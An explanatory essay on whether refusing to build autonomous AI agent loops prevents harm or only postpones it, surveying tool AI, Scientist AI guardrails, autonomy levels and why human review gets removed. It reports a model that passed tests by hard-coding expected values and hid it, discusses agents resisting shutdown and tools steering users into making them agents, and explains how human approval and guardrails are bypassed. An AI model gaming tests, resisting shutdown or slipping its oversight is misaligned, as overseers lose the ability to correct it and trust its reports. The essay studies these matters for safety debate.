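# Avoiding autonomous AI loops as a safety strategy: prevention or postponement

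## What an autonomous loop is, and the two claims about avoiding it

An autonomous AI loop is a cycle in which an AI system plans a step, takes it, observes the result and plans the next one, without a person deciding anything in between. Companies now use such loops to write software, search the web and run experiments. Some researchers and legislators want developers not to build the most capable of these systems, either permanently or for a long time. Their opponents reply that someone will build them anyway, and that a developer who abstains loses its influence over how they work. People in this dispute use "autonomy" to mean several different things, which a small example helps to separate.

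### One bug, with and without a person in the loop

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives fixing a broken export button as an example of a job for a new employee. Suppose an AI system does the job and a programmer must approve each step. The system reads the complaint and proposes to look at the function that writes the exported file. The programmer agrees. The system finds that the function fails when a file name contains a space and proposes a change, which the programmer reads and accepts. It then asks to run the project's tests. One fails because another part of the program relied on the old behaviour, so the system proposes to change that part too. The programmer, who knows that this part prints invoices, says no and tells the system to find another way.

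Without the approvals, the same system reads the complaint, edits the function, runs the tests, finds a failure, rewrites the invoice code, runs the tests again and reports success. The model is as capable as before, but it now goes from the test failure to rewriting the invoice code without anyone's approval, so the programmer's knowledge of invoices never enters the process. The human step is the point in a cycle where a person must decide or approve before the system continues.

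A case from Anthropic's own work looks much like the version without approvals. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the same work would normally take two to three days. Anthropic mentions no human decision between the first prompt and the fix.

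A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold turns that text into action. It is ordinary software that feeds the model its prompts, keeps a memory for it, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. In many scaffolds, the human step is a single instruction in the code that shows the command and waits for a yes. Developers can also train the model itself end to end to act over many steps, rewarding the final result of a long task (such as passing tests) and leaving the steps to the model. Either approach produces an agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself. The alternative is usually called tool AI, a system that answers, predicts or recommends and leaves every action to people.

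### Five levels between tool and agent

Most products fall between requiring approval at every step and requiring none. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts them by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and runs the job; the agent helps on request and executes nothing unapproved |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, edits the plan directly, can take over at any time |
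| 3 | Consultant | Comments on plans and results and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Answers when the agent hits a blocker, such as a login, a failure or a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

The paper's example at all five levels is a user who wants help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, its tools and the computer it works on stay the same throughout. At Level 1, the user opens a search engine and the agent suggests queries. At Level 3, the agent drafts a research plan and redrafts it when the user objects that the data analysis comes too early. At Level 4, the agent shows the plan for information only and interrupts the user to ask for a password or software key. At Level 5, the agent downloads the data, writes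 the analysis and delivers a finished report. An autonomous loop covers the whole job at Level 5, but at Levels 3 and 4 it runs only from one consultation or approval to the next.

The levels differ only in the user's role, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can only call a calculator, but does so all day without supervision, has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has a web browser and a code editor but must ask before acting has high agency and low autonomy. A developer worried about autonomous loops can therefore restrict at least two things, the agent's tools and its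 freedom to use them without approval.

Two details make the scheme less useful for this dispute. First, Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system, so an agent can meet the definition of Level 2 collaboration with no human involved. Second, the test they sketch for assigning levels starts by running the agent alone, and rates it Level 5 if it reaches a set success rate. This comes close to measuring capability, which they had wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

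If autonomy is a choice separate from capability, developers can decline to add it. The larger difficulty is that, for the same reason, anyone else with access to the capable model can add it later, perhaps by deleting the line of code that waits for human approval.

### Bugs, long errands and successors

The export button is a task loop, in which the system does one assigned job and then stops. Some agents now run much longer. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by the time a skilled person would need, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Anthropic expects AI systems to be able to complete weeks-long tasks in 2027 if the trend holds. Anthropic's agents also delegate hours of work to other agents. Longer loops differ in character because an agent working for days will face choices that nobody foresaw when setting the goal, quite possibly while the person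 who set it is asleep.

In a research loop, AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then help to build the next ones. Anthropic regularly runs a small version of one cycle. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the same result faster. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats the process. On its own, this is a task loop with a fixed goal, much like the bug example. It becomes part of a research loop only when the faster code is used to train the next Claude. People can still take part in a research loop, and at present they choose most of the problems. A research loop without people is full recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic defines as a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company says that it has not reached that point and that doing so is not inevitable.

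The distinction matters because proposals to refuse autonomy draw their lines in different places:

- *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reserves the term "fully autonomous" for AI that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. An agent that spends two days on an assigned bug, with someone answerable for it, would seem to pass.
- The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants no system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Systems that lack one of the three remain open, so a narrow autonomous bug-fixer is fine.
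- The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports a 14-day waiting period before Anthropic uses a new frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached so far, to improve future AI. This restrains the research loop alone. The same model may fix bugs for customers from its first day.

Most of the current argument is about the research loop. In its introduction, the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement* calls using AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate over slowing down. But a research loop consists largely of task loops, so a rule against research loops has to define which bug fixes count as part of one.

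### The two claims

One claim is that refusing to build autonomous systems only postpones them and makes their arrival worse. In its strongest form, the argument is that developers who build only tools will still make them better at planning, coding and reasoning, since a good tool needs these skills. Turning such a tool into an agent then takes only a scaffold and perhaps some extra training, and someone will eventually do it for profit or out of curiosity. The first serious autonomous systems would therefore run on very strong models, and nobody would have practice in setting their permissions or reading their logs. Developers in a hurry would take the quickest route, which may well be end-to-end training with little structure that a person could inspect. If developers had built agents while the models were weak, the early mistakes would have been small, and there would have been time to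 choose the structure carefully.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes two supporting arguments, although he does not oppose slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends not only on whether people build AI but also on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Those who abstain have no direct influence over any of this in other people's systems. His second argument comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he recalls that calls to pause in 2023 made little sense to him because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents. He compares investigating their alignment (whether they reliably do what people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a world that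 never builds agents will learn little about them however long it waits.

The opposing claim is that slower autonomy lowers long-term danger, and its strongest version does not require anyone to abstain forever. Capability and safety advance at different speeds, and the danger comes from the gap between them. The same misalignment that causes an embarrassing incident in a weak agent may cause a catastrophe in a much more capable one. Researchers need calendar time to find failures, understand them and check the repairs, and legislatures are slower still. Amodei thinks that one or two extra years spent on alignment before models reach critical levels could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Aguirre adds a reason that would hold even if the technical problem were solved. He argues that handing control to systems beyond human control is irreversible, so humanity should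 decide on it deliberately rather than drift into it through a race between companies.

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about doing without autonomous systems and the second is about pace. Amodei holds a good deal of both. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but still wants to slow it down. The two views disagree about what should happen during a delay. On the first view, a useful delay includes weak, closely watched agents. Someone who takes the second view may answer that each such agent is also a step towards strong ones, and that market pressure will soon lead developers to make it more capable.

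### What "viable" can mean

Whether avoidance is a viable strategy depends on what it has to achieve, and its advocates want at least three different things from it.

A few people want a permanent substitute for autonomous agents. The forum post *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI* argues that even aligned superintelligent agents would very probably bring about a kind of existential catastrophe, because the author's idea of a good future depends on people's own autonomy and such agents would leave little room for it. Safety research can't answer that objection, since it applies even to aligned agents. In Congress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, which would restrict a level of capability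 rather than the autonomous loop. A permanent substitute works only if every developer keeps to it indefinitely, so this reading of avoidance is the most open to the criticism that it is merely postponement.

More often, avoidance is meant to be temporary. Aguirre would have people rely on tool AI now and allows that they may "eventually choose to develop yet more powerful and more sovereign systems", once they have the science and institutions to do it safely. natezsharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, likewise wants to pause work on the most general systems until safety, governance and verification catch up, and points out that societies have sometimes declined to deploy dangerous technologies. "It only postpones" is hardly an objection to a temporary measure, since postponement is the purpose. But the delay has to last long enough, and enough participants have to join it. To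 secure participation, Aguirre proposes that governments count and cap computing power and make developers of the riskiest systems strictly liable for harm. He thinks the caps can be enforced because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

Restraint by a single developer requires much less agreement but also achieves less. Anthropic writes that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less", because it would change who leads without creating the missing wider deliberation. Its own 14-day wait is an example of such restraint, offered as an experiment and partly as an example to others. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the wait absurdly small. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon,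 when the driver ought to stop. After reading the actual commitment, he changed the reduced speed in his comparison from 50 km/h to 85 km/h.

Whichever of these one has in mind, the answer turns on four quantities, none of which anyone knows well:

1. How far others follow. If they do not, a refusal mostly changes who builds the first strong agents. If the few developers at the frontier all follow, it changes the date for everyone.
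2. How much capability piles up in the meantime. A delay during which models keep improving as tools can end in a jump (the usual word for the unused stock is "overhang"), while a delay that also slows the models need not.
3. What people use the time for. Amodei's question about the 2023 proposals, what one would do with the extra time, applies to every later proposal too, and it is awkward for a plan that leaves researchers with no agents to examine.
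4. Whether early design lasts. The case for building agents early assumes that the permissions and readable steps of a weak system will carry over to its strong descendants. If developers throw that structure out as soon as end-to-end training works better, building early brings the danger forward and fixes very little.

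## How keeping a human between plan and action is meant to prevent harm

The best-known argument for the human step comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group working on how to make a future superhuman AI "friendly". In the relevant part, which a forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he objects that the institute assumed any very capable AI would be an agent. His counterexample is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can take, change or ignore that route. The program plans routes far better than Karnofsky does, but it has no reason to trick him.

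Karnofsky reduces the distinction between tool and agent to two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool shows a person the action, its likely intermediate results and the alternatives that also scored well. Because the intelligence is all in the first step, which the two programs share, a tool could in principle be as clever as any agent. If a programmer can separate the two steps, they can build either one by choosing which second step to write. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on Jeopardy!, but it could equally have listed its candidate answers with their scores.

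Karnofsky's tool has no aim that confinement would frustrate, unlike the agent locked in a box that some of his contemporaries pictured when they discussed question-answering AI. If more data would improve an answer, the tool recommends collecting more. Karnofsky adds that once such requests had proved safe, programmers could let the tool skip human review of them, one domain at a time. The original proposal for keeping the human step therefore included a procedure for removing parts of it.

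### What the step stops and what it lets through

Human review helps most clearly when an action can't be undone. If a tool recommends deleting the wrong archive, the archive survives until someone follows the advice. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm in 1980, when American military computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The computers worked as tools, since they issued the report and left the decision to people. But without a second source of information, those people would have had to decide whether to believe the report with no way to check it.

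The human step also interrupts the pursuit of a goal over time. An agent observes the result of its last action and tries something else if it failed, including when it failed because a person was trying to stop the agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) repeats the standard argument that this is dangerous because staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a capable agent may resist shutdown even though nobody gave it that aim. A tool of the kind Karnofsky describes is finished once it displays its answer. It does not monitor whether the user follows the advice, and switching it off at that point does not interfere with any goal it is pursuing.

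Keeping a human between plan and action does very little to stop a malicious user, because that user is the human who decides whether to act. Bengio and colleagues mention bioweapon design and propaganda tailored to swing an election, and a system that only answers questions could help with both. Karnofsky considered the related case of a programmer who launches an agent to gain power. He thought such a person would ignore safety theory anyway, and that the remedy was security.

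Advice that is convincing but wrong can also pass human review. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute made this point in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, arguing that Karnofsky's second step, describing the plan in a user-friendly way, is harder than it sounds. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the true answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein folds as predicted, so anyone who approves the plan would be taking it on faith.

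The obvious fix, requiring plans that people understand, makes the program choose its explanations by their predicted effect on the reader, which is already a way of acting on the reader. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient despairs and dies by suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

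Karnofsky's specification avoids this trap because his second step doesn't maximise anything. The program picks the plan first and then describes it, and the reader's reaction to the description isn't part of the score. But an explanation written without regard to its effect on the reader may be one they can't use. The separation also doesn't help when nobody can check the answer. In those cases the human step only delays approval, even before anyone tires of reading proposals.

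### Semi-autonomous agents and a ban on the top level

Karnofsky's tool leaves every action to people. Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face ask for much less. They sort systems by how much of the program's behaviour a model controls.

| Type of system | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow; the software just prints its output | Everything |
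| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | How functions run, including the inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, in what order, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and executes | Nothing |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues against building the last of its five types of agent, defined as "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". The reason is clearest for security. With the first four types, developers decide which code the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block all communication with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code may open a channel that the developers never thought of.

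The more general claim is that risk to people rises as users cede control. Mitchell and colleagues drew 14 values from product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, then considered how the benefits and risks for each value change as autonomy increases. For five values, such as efficiency and equity, they find that more autonomy can both help and harm. For the other nine, including safety, security and privacy, they judge that risk rises. Their classification is based on reasoning and includes no accident rates, so it is better evidence of how autonomy could raise risk than of a measured trend. They also find no clear benefit unique to the last type, a position that is harder to defend now that companies use agents mainly to write and run code.

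Mitchell and colleagues would accept the multi-step agent as semi-autonomous, even though it can run an autonomous loop as long as the developers fixed the set of functions in advance. They say the merits of such a system depend on its degree of autonomy, the complexity of its tasks and the nature of human involvement, but their ban applies to code the system writes itself.

The other difficulty is that the table and the definition can lead to different classifications of ordinary coding agents. An agent that repairs software constantly writes and executes new code, which puts it in the last row of the table. But if it works inside a sealed copy of the project, it arguably never goes beyond predefined constraints. A regulator would have to choose between these readings, and the choice would determine whether a very common commercial product is legal. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* avoids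 this problem because it draws the line based on who sets the objectives, not who writes the code. It also rejects any expiry date for the ban, on the grounds that some of its arguments will always apply.

### Taking one ingredient away

Other proposals assume that dangerous agency needs several ingredients at once, so removing one is enough to prevent it. Aguirre, for example, would ban systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The ban would still allow a superhuman drug-discovery robot that acts alone but knows only its own field, a general assistant that acts alone but is no more intelligent than people, and a passive system that is both general and superhuman, like Karnofsky's tool.

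Bengio and colleagues use a slightly different set of ingredients, namely intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), and think that removing any one of them would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the world to another, other things being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to assign accurate probabilities is not, but it becomes goal-directed if its designers count one class twice as heavily as another. Like Aguirre, Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow agents might be safe enough, though they warn that several narrow systems could collude.

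Scientist AI is a proposed two-part system that would be intelligent but have no goals. As an extra safeguard, it could only answer questions, giving probabilities.

The first is a world model. Given a body of observations, it generates theories that could explain them, written as statements about causes and effects. It does not settle on a single theory. Each theory receives a weight, which follows from Bayes' rule:

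weight of a theory ∝ (probability of the data if the theory is true) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

A theory gets more weight the better it fits the data and the shorter it is. If two theories fit equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 as much weight.

The second part is an inference machine, a neural network that takes a question X and a possible answer Y and estimates how probable Y is given X. In principle it asks every theory for its prediction and averages them by weight:

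P(Y given X) = sum over all theories of (weight of the theory) × P(Y given X, if the theory is true)

Nobody can compute this sum exactly, so the network learns to approximate it, partly from artificial examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the game of Go. Its rules fit on a page of code, but playing well requires a large network trained on games generated from those rules.

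The treatment of uncertainty affects safety through this averaging. Suppose an agent proposes an action, and two theories explain the evidence equally well. One gives the action a 40% chance of causing serious harm and the other gives it none. Ordinary training can settle on either theory, since both fit the data, and a system that learned the second would report no danger. The weighted average is 20%, which is far too high a risk to go ahead.

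Scientist AI would check agents in the same way, as a "guardrail". It works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Ambiguous cases can be passed to people, but ordinarily the guardrail alone decides whether to block an action, so the agent still runs an autonomous loop. The advantage is that the guardrail could evaluate a protein or a chess position that a person can't.

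Bengio has continued the work with a team at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the team released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* in July 2026, with a mathematical framework for a system that predicts honestly and pursues no goals. LawZero also lists a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and others, which uses the same three ingredients. A mathematical safety case does not by itself settle the practical doubt that Bengio and colleagues raised in 2025, when researchers had tried the inference methods only on narrow subjects with short theories, using networks much smaller than frontier models.

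### A planner that recommends an agent

Critics have attacked tool AI on technical grounds from the beginning. Stuart Armstrong makes one of the simplest arguments in *Tools want to become agents*. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal using the resources they control, such as money, energy and social influence, one of those resources is the AI itself, which may well be the most effective. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to run the AI as an agent with that goal. This may not be explicit in the plan, which might be a complicated scheme that makes the AI an agent as a side effect, or might lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its recommendations.

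A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits only the suggesting, and the plan can still describe something that runs for years. Armstrong also conceded that his was a toy example whose relevance to real systems remained to be shown.

The argument requires only that automation is the most efficient plan, which is often true, and that someone reads the plan and agrees to it. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't require the tool to want anything. Human review works when the recommendation is explicit, because a person can refuse it. It fails when the person can't tell what the plan would do, or understands it and approves it because of the savings.

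Scientist AI is less exposed to this danger because it estimates probabilities instead of searching for the best plan. But Bengio and colleagues admit that the danger can return as soon as a user asks for plans, since picking the most promising plan resembles maximising a reward. One of their safeguards is to ask the AI about a hypothetical world in which its answer has no effect, for instance because someone deletes it unread. A plan that works by influencing the reader has no advantage in that world. If the planner were general and superhuman, Aguirre's rule would permit it but forbid what it recommends, so protection would depend entirely on people obeying the rule. Mitchell and colleagues' fixed set of functions blocks the plan only if the set contains no way to launch another agent.

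### Search inside the predictor

Yudkowsky's objection concerns the first step, the calculation that tool and agent share. Karnofsky had sketched it as a loop that scores every possible action. Real planners can't do this, and even Google Maps doesn't check every possible route. In hard problems, the difficulty is finding good candidates at all. Computer scientists took 15 years to prove that some position of the Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that outperforms humanity on such problems would have to do original research and write its own code before it displayed anything. On this view, a strong tool contains much goal-directed activity, and the display at the end shows little of it.

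Karnofsky had answered an earlier version of this argument by pointing to existing software, which routinely does powerful optimisation and then just displays a list. That seems right as far as it goes, since a program can search hard for a short route without preferring any state of the world, and the search is harmless if it affects nothing outside the computation. The worry is about where the search gets its target. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its engineers want. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes passed software tests by returning the expected values without solving the problem, and according to users sometimes hid that it had done so. This is good evidence that rewarding results can produce behaviour nobody asked for. It counts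 against calling such a model a tool, but it is much weaker evidence about a predictor that was never rewarded for results.

Scientist AI is supposed to be that predictor, and Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why no hidden agent should form inside it. Training changes only the network's own parameters, using a fixed dataset, so the system never learns that influencing the world brings any benefit. Each consistent question has one correct probability, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its consequences. It carries no memory from one question to the next in which a goal could persist. A theory with a hidden agenda would also be longer than one without, and ten extra bits already reduce a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024. Finally, an agenda would use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions.

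The argument from length is weaker than the number makes it seem. A theory of a world full of people has to describe agents anyway, so it may already contain much of the machinery for goal-directed behaviour, and the agenda would add only the bits needed for the rest. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the safety argument that relies on each question having a single correct answer. If a question assumes something impossible, any probability satisfies the training objective, so they would have the system reject such questions. A published forecast can also make itself true. An election prediction may shift votes, for example, so that several different predictions would each be correct once people had heard them. Asking what would happen if no forecast were published removes this ambiguity, but the answer can still influence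 people who read it. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have a second copy of the system judge whether to release it. The guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite computing power, and a real network will sometimes miss a good theory altogether.

### A few lines of code

The objection with the most practical force grants everything so far. Suppose that the predictor is honest and contains no agent. A short script can still do the following:

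1. Ask the predictor what a competent agent pursuing goal G would do next, given the record so far.
2. Carry out the answer.
3. Add the result to the record.
4. Return to the first line.

The goal is now in the question and the memory is in the record, so it no longer matters that the predictor has neither of its own. Bengio and colleagues describe this conversion themselves and say it could happen by accident or on purpose. They also note that a language model trained only to predict human text already works this way. If the prompt contains a goal, the model continues with what a person with that goal would probably have written.

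The other proposals are no better protected. Karnofsky's tool becomes an agent when someone replaces the instruction to display with an instruction to execute. Mitchell and colleagues' multi-step agent becomes the kind they would forbid when a developer adds a function that runs code. In Aguirre's scheme, a single script could turn the general and superhuman but passive system into the thing he wants to prohibit. The narrow systems he permits are much safer in this respect, since no script will give a drug-discovery model knowledge of banking. His caps on computing power are also relevant, because they limit how capable a model can become whether or not it acts.

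One also can't assume that programmers will naturally write software that shows a person its plan before acting. Karnofsky thought they would, but Yudkowsky pointed out that most software acts without human approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture. People notice the programs that make suggestions because the others run out of sight.

One reply is that turning a predictor into an agent usually requires somebody to decide to do it, and laws can address that decision. A guardrail can also screen each question and answer, including the question in the first line of the script. But it works only while the predictor's owner keeps it on, and anyone with a copy of the model can leave it out. Bengio and colleagues accept that no technical measure is sufficient here and also call for legislation and international treaties.

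### What a tool-only rule would have to forbid

A rule that simply says "build tools, not agents" therefore covers very little. To keep tools as tools, it would have to reach at least five other things:

- Software that executes a model's answers and feeds the results back. Such scripts are short and use ordinary commands, so a ban on writing them would be close to unenforceable without control over the models they call.
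- Long series of questions that together run an agent. Each may look innocent, so the provider has to keep records across questions. The predictor can still be without memory, but the service around it can't.
- Further training that rewards a predictor for results in the world, because this gives it the preferences that its designers left out.
- Free circulation of strong general models. Once people can download the model, they can do all of the above on their own machines, and no provider will see it.
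- Approval without judgement. An employee who carries out every recommendation unread completes the loop as surely as the script does. The rule would have to require someone who has independent information, enough time to use it, and the authority to refuse.

Mitchell and colleagues accept supervised agents, so their position requires only part of this list, mainly limits on running self-written code. A regime that permits tools of any strength but no agents requires the whole list. Much of its effort would go into controlling who may use the strongest predictors and for what. The stakes would rise as the predictors improved, because a better predictor would give more planning ability to anyone who broke the rules.

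## Why the human step tends to be removed

Most people who remove the human step do so because it is slow or they get tired of clicking, not because they want to evade a rule. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, mainly a reply to Karnofsky's proposal, gives two reasons to expect agents to displace tools. Agents are worth more money because they deliver results and not just advice. They also learn better because they can choose their own data, computation and experiments. If Gwern is right on both counts, a company that sticks to tools will sell products that do less and have learned less.

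### Results and advice

Gwern's economic argument starts from what customers want. Someone who asks for driving directions would rather be at the destination without having driven. Advice about a stock is useless if the opportunity lasts only a few microseconds. Commercial use in 2025 is consistent with this argument. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025), 77% of companies' use of Claude through Anthropic's programming interface was automation, often of whole tasks. The figure doesn't show how much human review is left, because an employee may still read the output of a fully delegated task.

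Advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team, shows how the human role can shrink. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, much weaker players won by picking among the program's suggestions. By Gwern's account, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games from around 2007, and people now mostly prepare openings. Because a mistake in chess loses only a game and everyone can see who won, nothing keeps humans in the role once they stop helping.

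Gwern suspects that something similar is true of airline pilots, since human error now causes most accidents. That evidence is weaker because accident counts include accidents that pilots caused but not those they prevented.

### Learning by acting

The other argument is that taking actions can improve even prediction, which seems to require none. Gwern's example is an image classifier that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat, and so learns to label everything a dog. It would improve quickly if it could request more photos of cats.

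A system that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose a drug starts to work at some unknown dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and each test shows whether a given dose works. A system that receives results for random doses needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the threshold to within a milligram. A system that picks the doses can test 500 milligrams, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, halving the range each time. It needs about ten tests, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. On problems of this kind, a passive learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε to reduce the error to ε, while an active learner needs a number proportional to log(1/ε).

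Gwern finds similar gains elsewhere. Networks do better when they choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to compute. Programs can tune a network's training settings or design its architecture. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional strength by predicting human moves and superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern concedes that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

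Much of this list doesn't require an autonomous loop outside the laboratory. A language model that concentrates on certain words in a question only prints an answer. AlphaGo played itself on a simulated board, but its developers could then have used it as a tool that displays the best move. So the argument mostly favours autonomy during training, and people can keep the human step when they use the result. The argument is stronger against systems such as Scientist AI, which would learn from a fixed dataset, and strongest in AI research itself. A system that selects training data, tunes settings and designs the next network already does much of the work in a research loop.

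Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents do at least as well as tools. An agent can turn itself into a tool by doing nothing except communicate. The options open to agents therefore include everything open to tools, and the best choice from a larger set can't be worse:

best score of any agent ≥ best score of any tool

He attaches two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and it needs to plan far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

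The proof is valid, but it compares only the best possible scores, and training may produce an agent that is far from the best. By the same reasoning, the worst possible agent is at least as bad as the worst possible tool. The comparison also depends on what the score includes. If it counts finished jobs and ignores deleted archives, the agent with the highest score may be one that deletes archives. An ideal agent scored on every harm would hold back whenever action was too risky, but nobody knows how to write such a score or reliably train a system to follow it. Exploration can also cause harm, since an agent learns which actions are harmful partly by taking them.

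### Six minutes of review

The economic argument for removing human review becomes stronger as machines speed up. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes of machine work followed by 6 minutes of human review. Review takes about 9% of the total time, but if the machine work becomes ten times faster, review takes half.

| Machine speed | Machine work | Total with review | Total without review | Gain from removing review |
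|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 min | 66 min | 60 min | 1.1-fold |
| 10 times faster | 6 min | 12 min | 6 min | 2-fold |
| 100 times faster | 0.6 min | 6.6 min | 0.6 min | 11-fold |

Removing the review saves six minutes in every row, but those minutes make up 9% of the total time at the machine's original speed and 91% when it is 100 times faster.

The general rule comes from computing, where it is known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the original time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

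overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example p is 60/66. As long as the six-minute review stays, the whole job can never become more than 11 times faster, however good the machine. The gain from removing the review has no such ceiling:

gain from removal = 1 + s × (review time / original machine time) = 1 + s/10

Gwern applies Amdahl's law to high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. He thinks this helps explain the losses at the trading firm Knight Capital, because a firm with few people in its loops may struggle to find a fault before the damage grows.

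The table assumes that nothing goes wrong. Suppose instead that one job in 200 contains a serious fault, that a careful reviewer would catch it, and that it would otherwise take ten hours of human work to repair. Spread over all jobs, the repairs cost three minutes each. With the fastest machine, an unreviewed job now takes 3.6 minutes on average, so the gain from removing the review falls from 11-fold to 1.8-fold. If one job in 100 has such a fault, the repairs cost six minutes per job and removing the review gains nothing at any machine speed. In general, removal saves time only if

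(share of jobs in which the reviewer catches a fault) × (repair time) < review time

Whether removing the human step brings a gain depends on how many faults reviewers catch and how much loss those faults would cause. A faster machine makes any gain larger, but speed affects whether there is a gain only indirectly, if faster agents also do the repairs.

### What reviewers catch

One common kind of human review seems to add very little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, in which the company's coding agent asks the user to allow a command before running it. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

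A test of attention gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a prepared environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

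The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. Developers may be more careful with code they care about. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) still accepts that confirmation fatigue is real. He asks for independent confirmation of a different Anthropic claim, about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

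In the example with one serious fault in 200 jobs, a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of the faults would save about 25 seconds of repair work per job, so spending six minutes on each review would be wasteful. The comparison is rough, because clicking on a prompt is much quicker than a six-minute review. Still, it suggests how approval can become a habit, which then gives the system's owner a sound reason to remove it.

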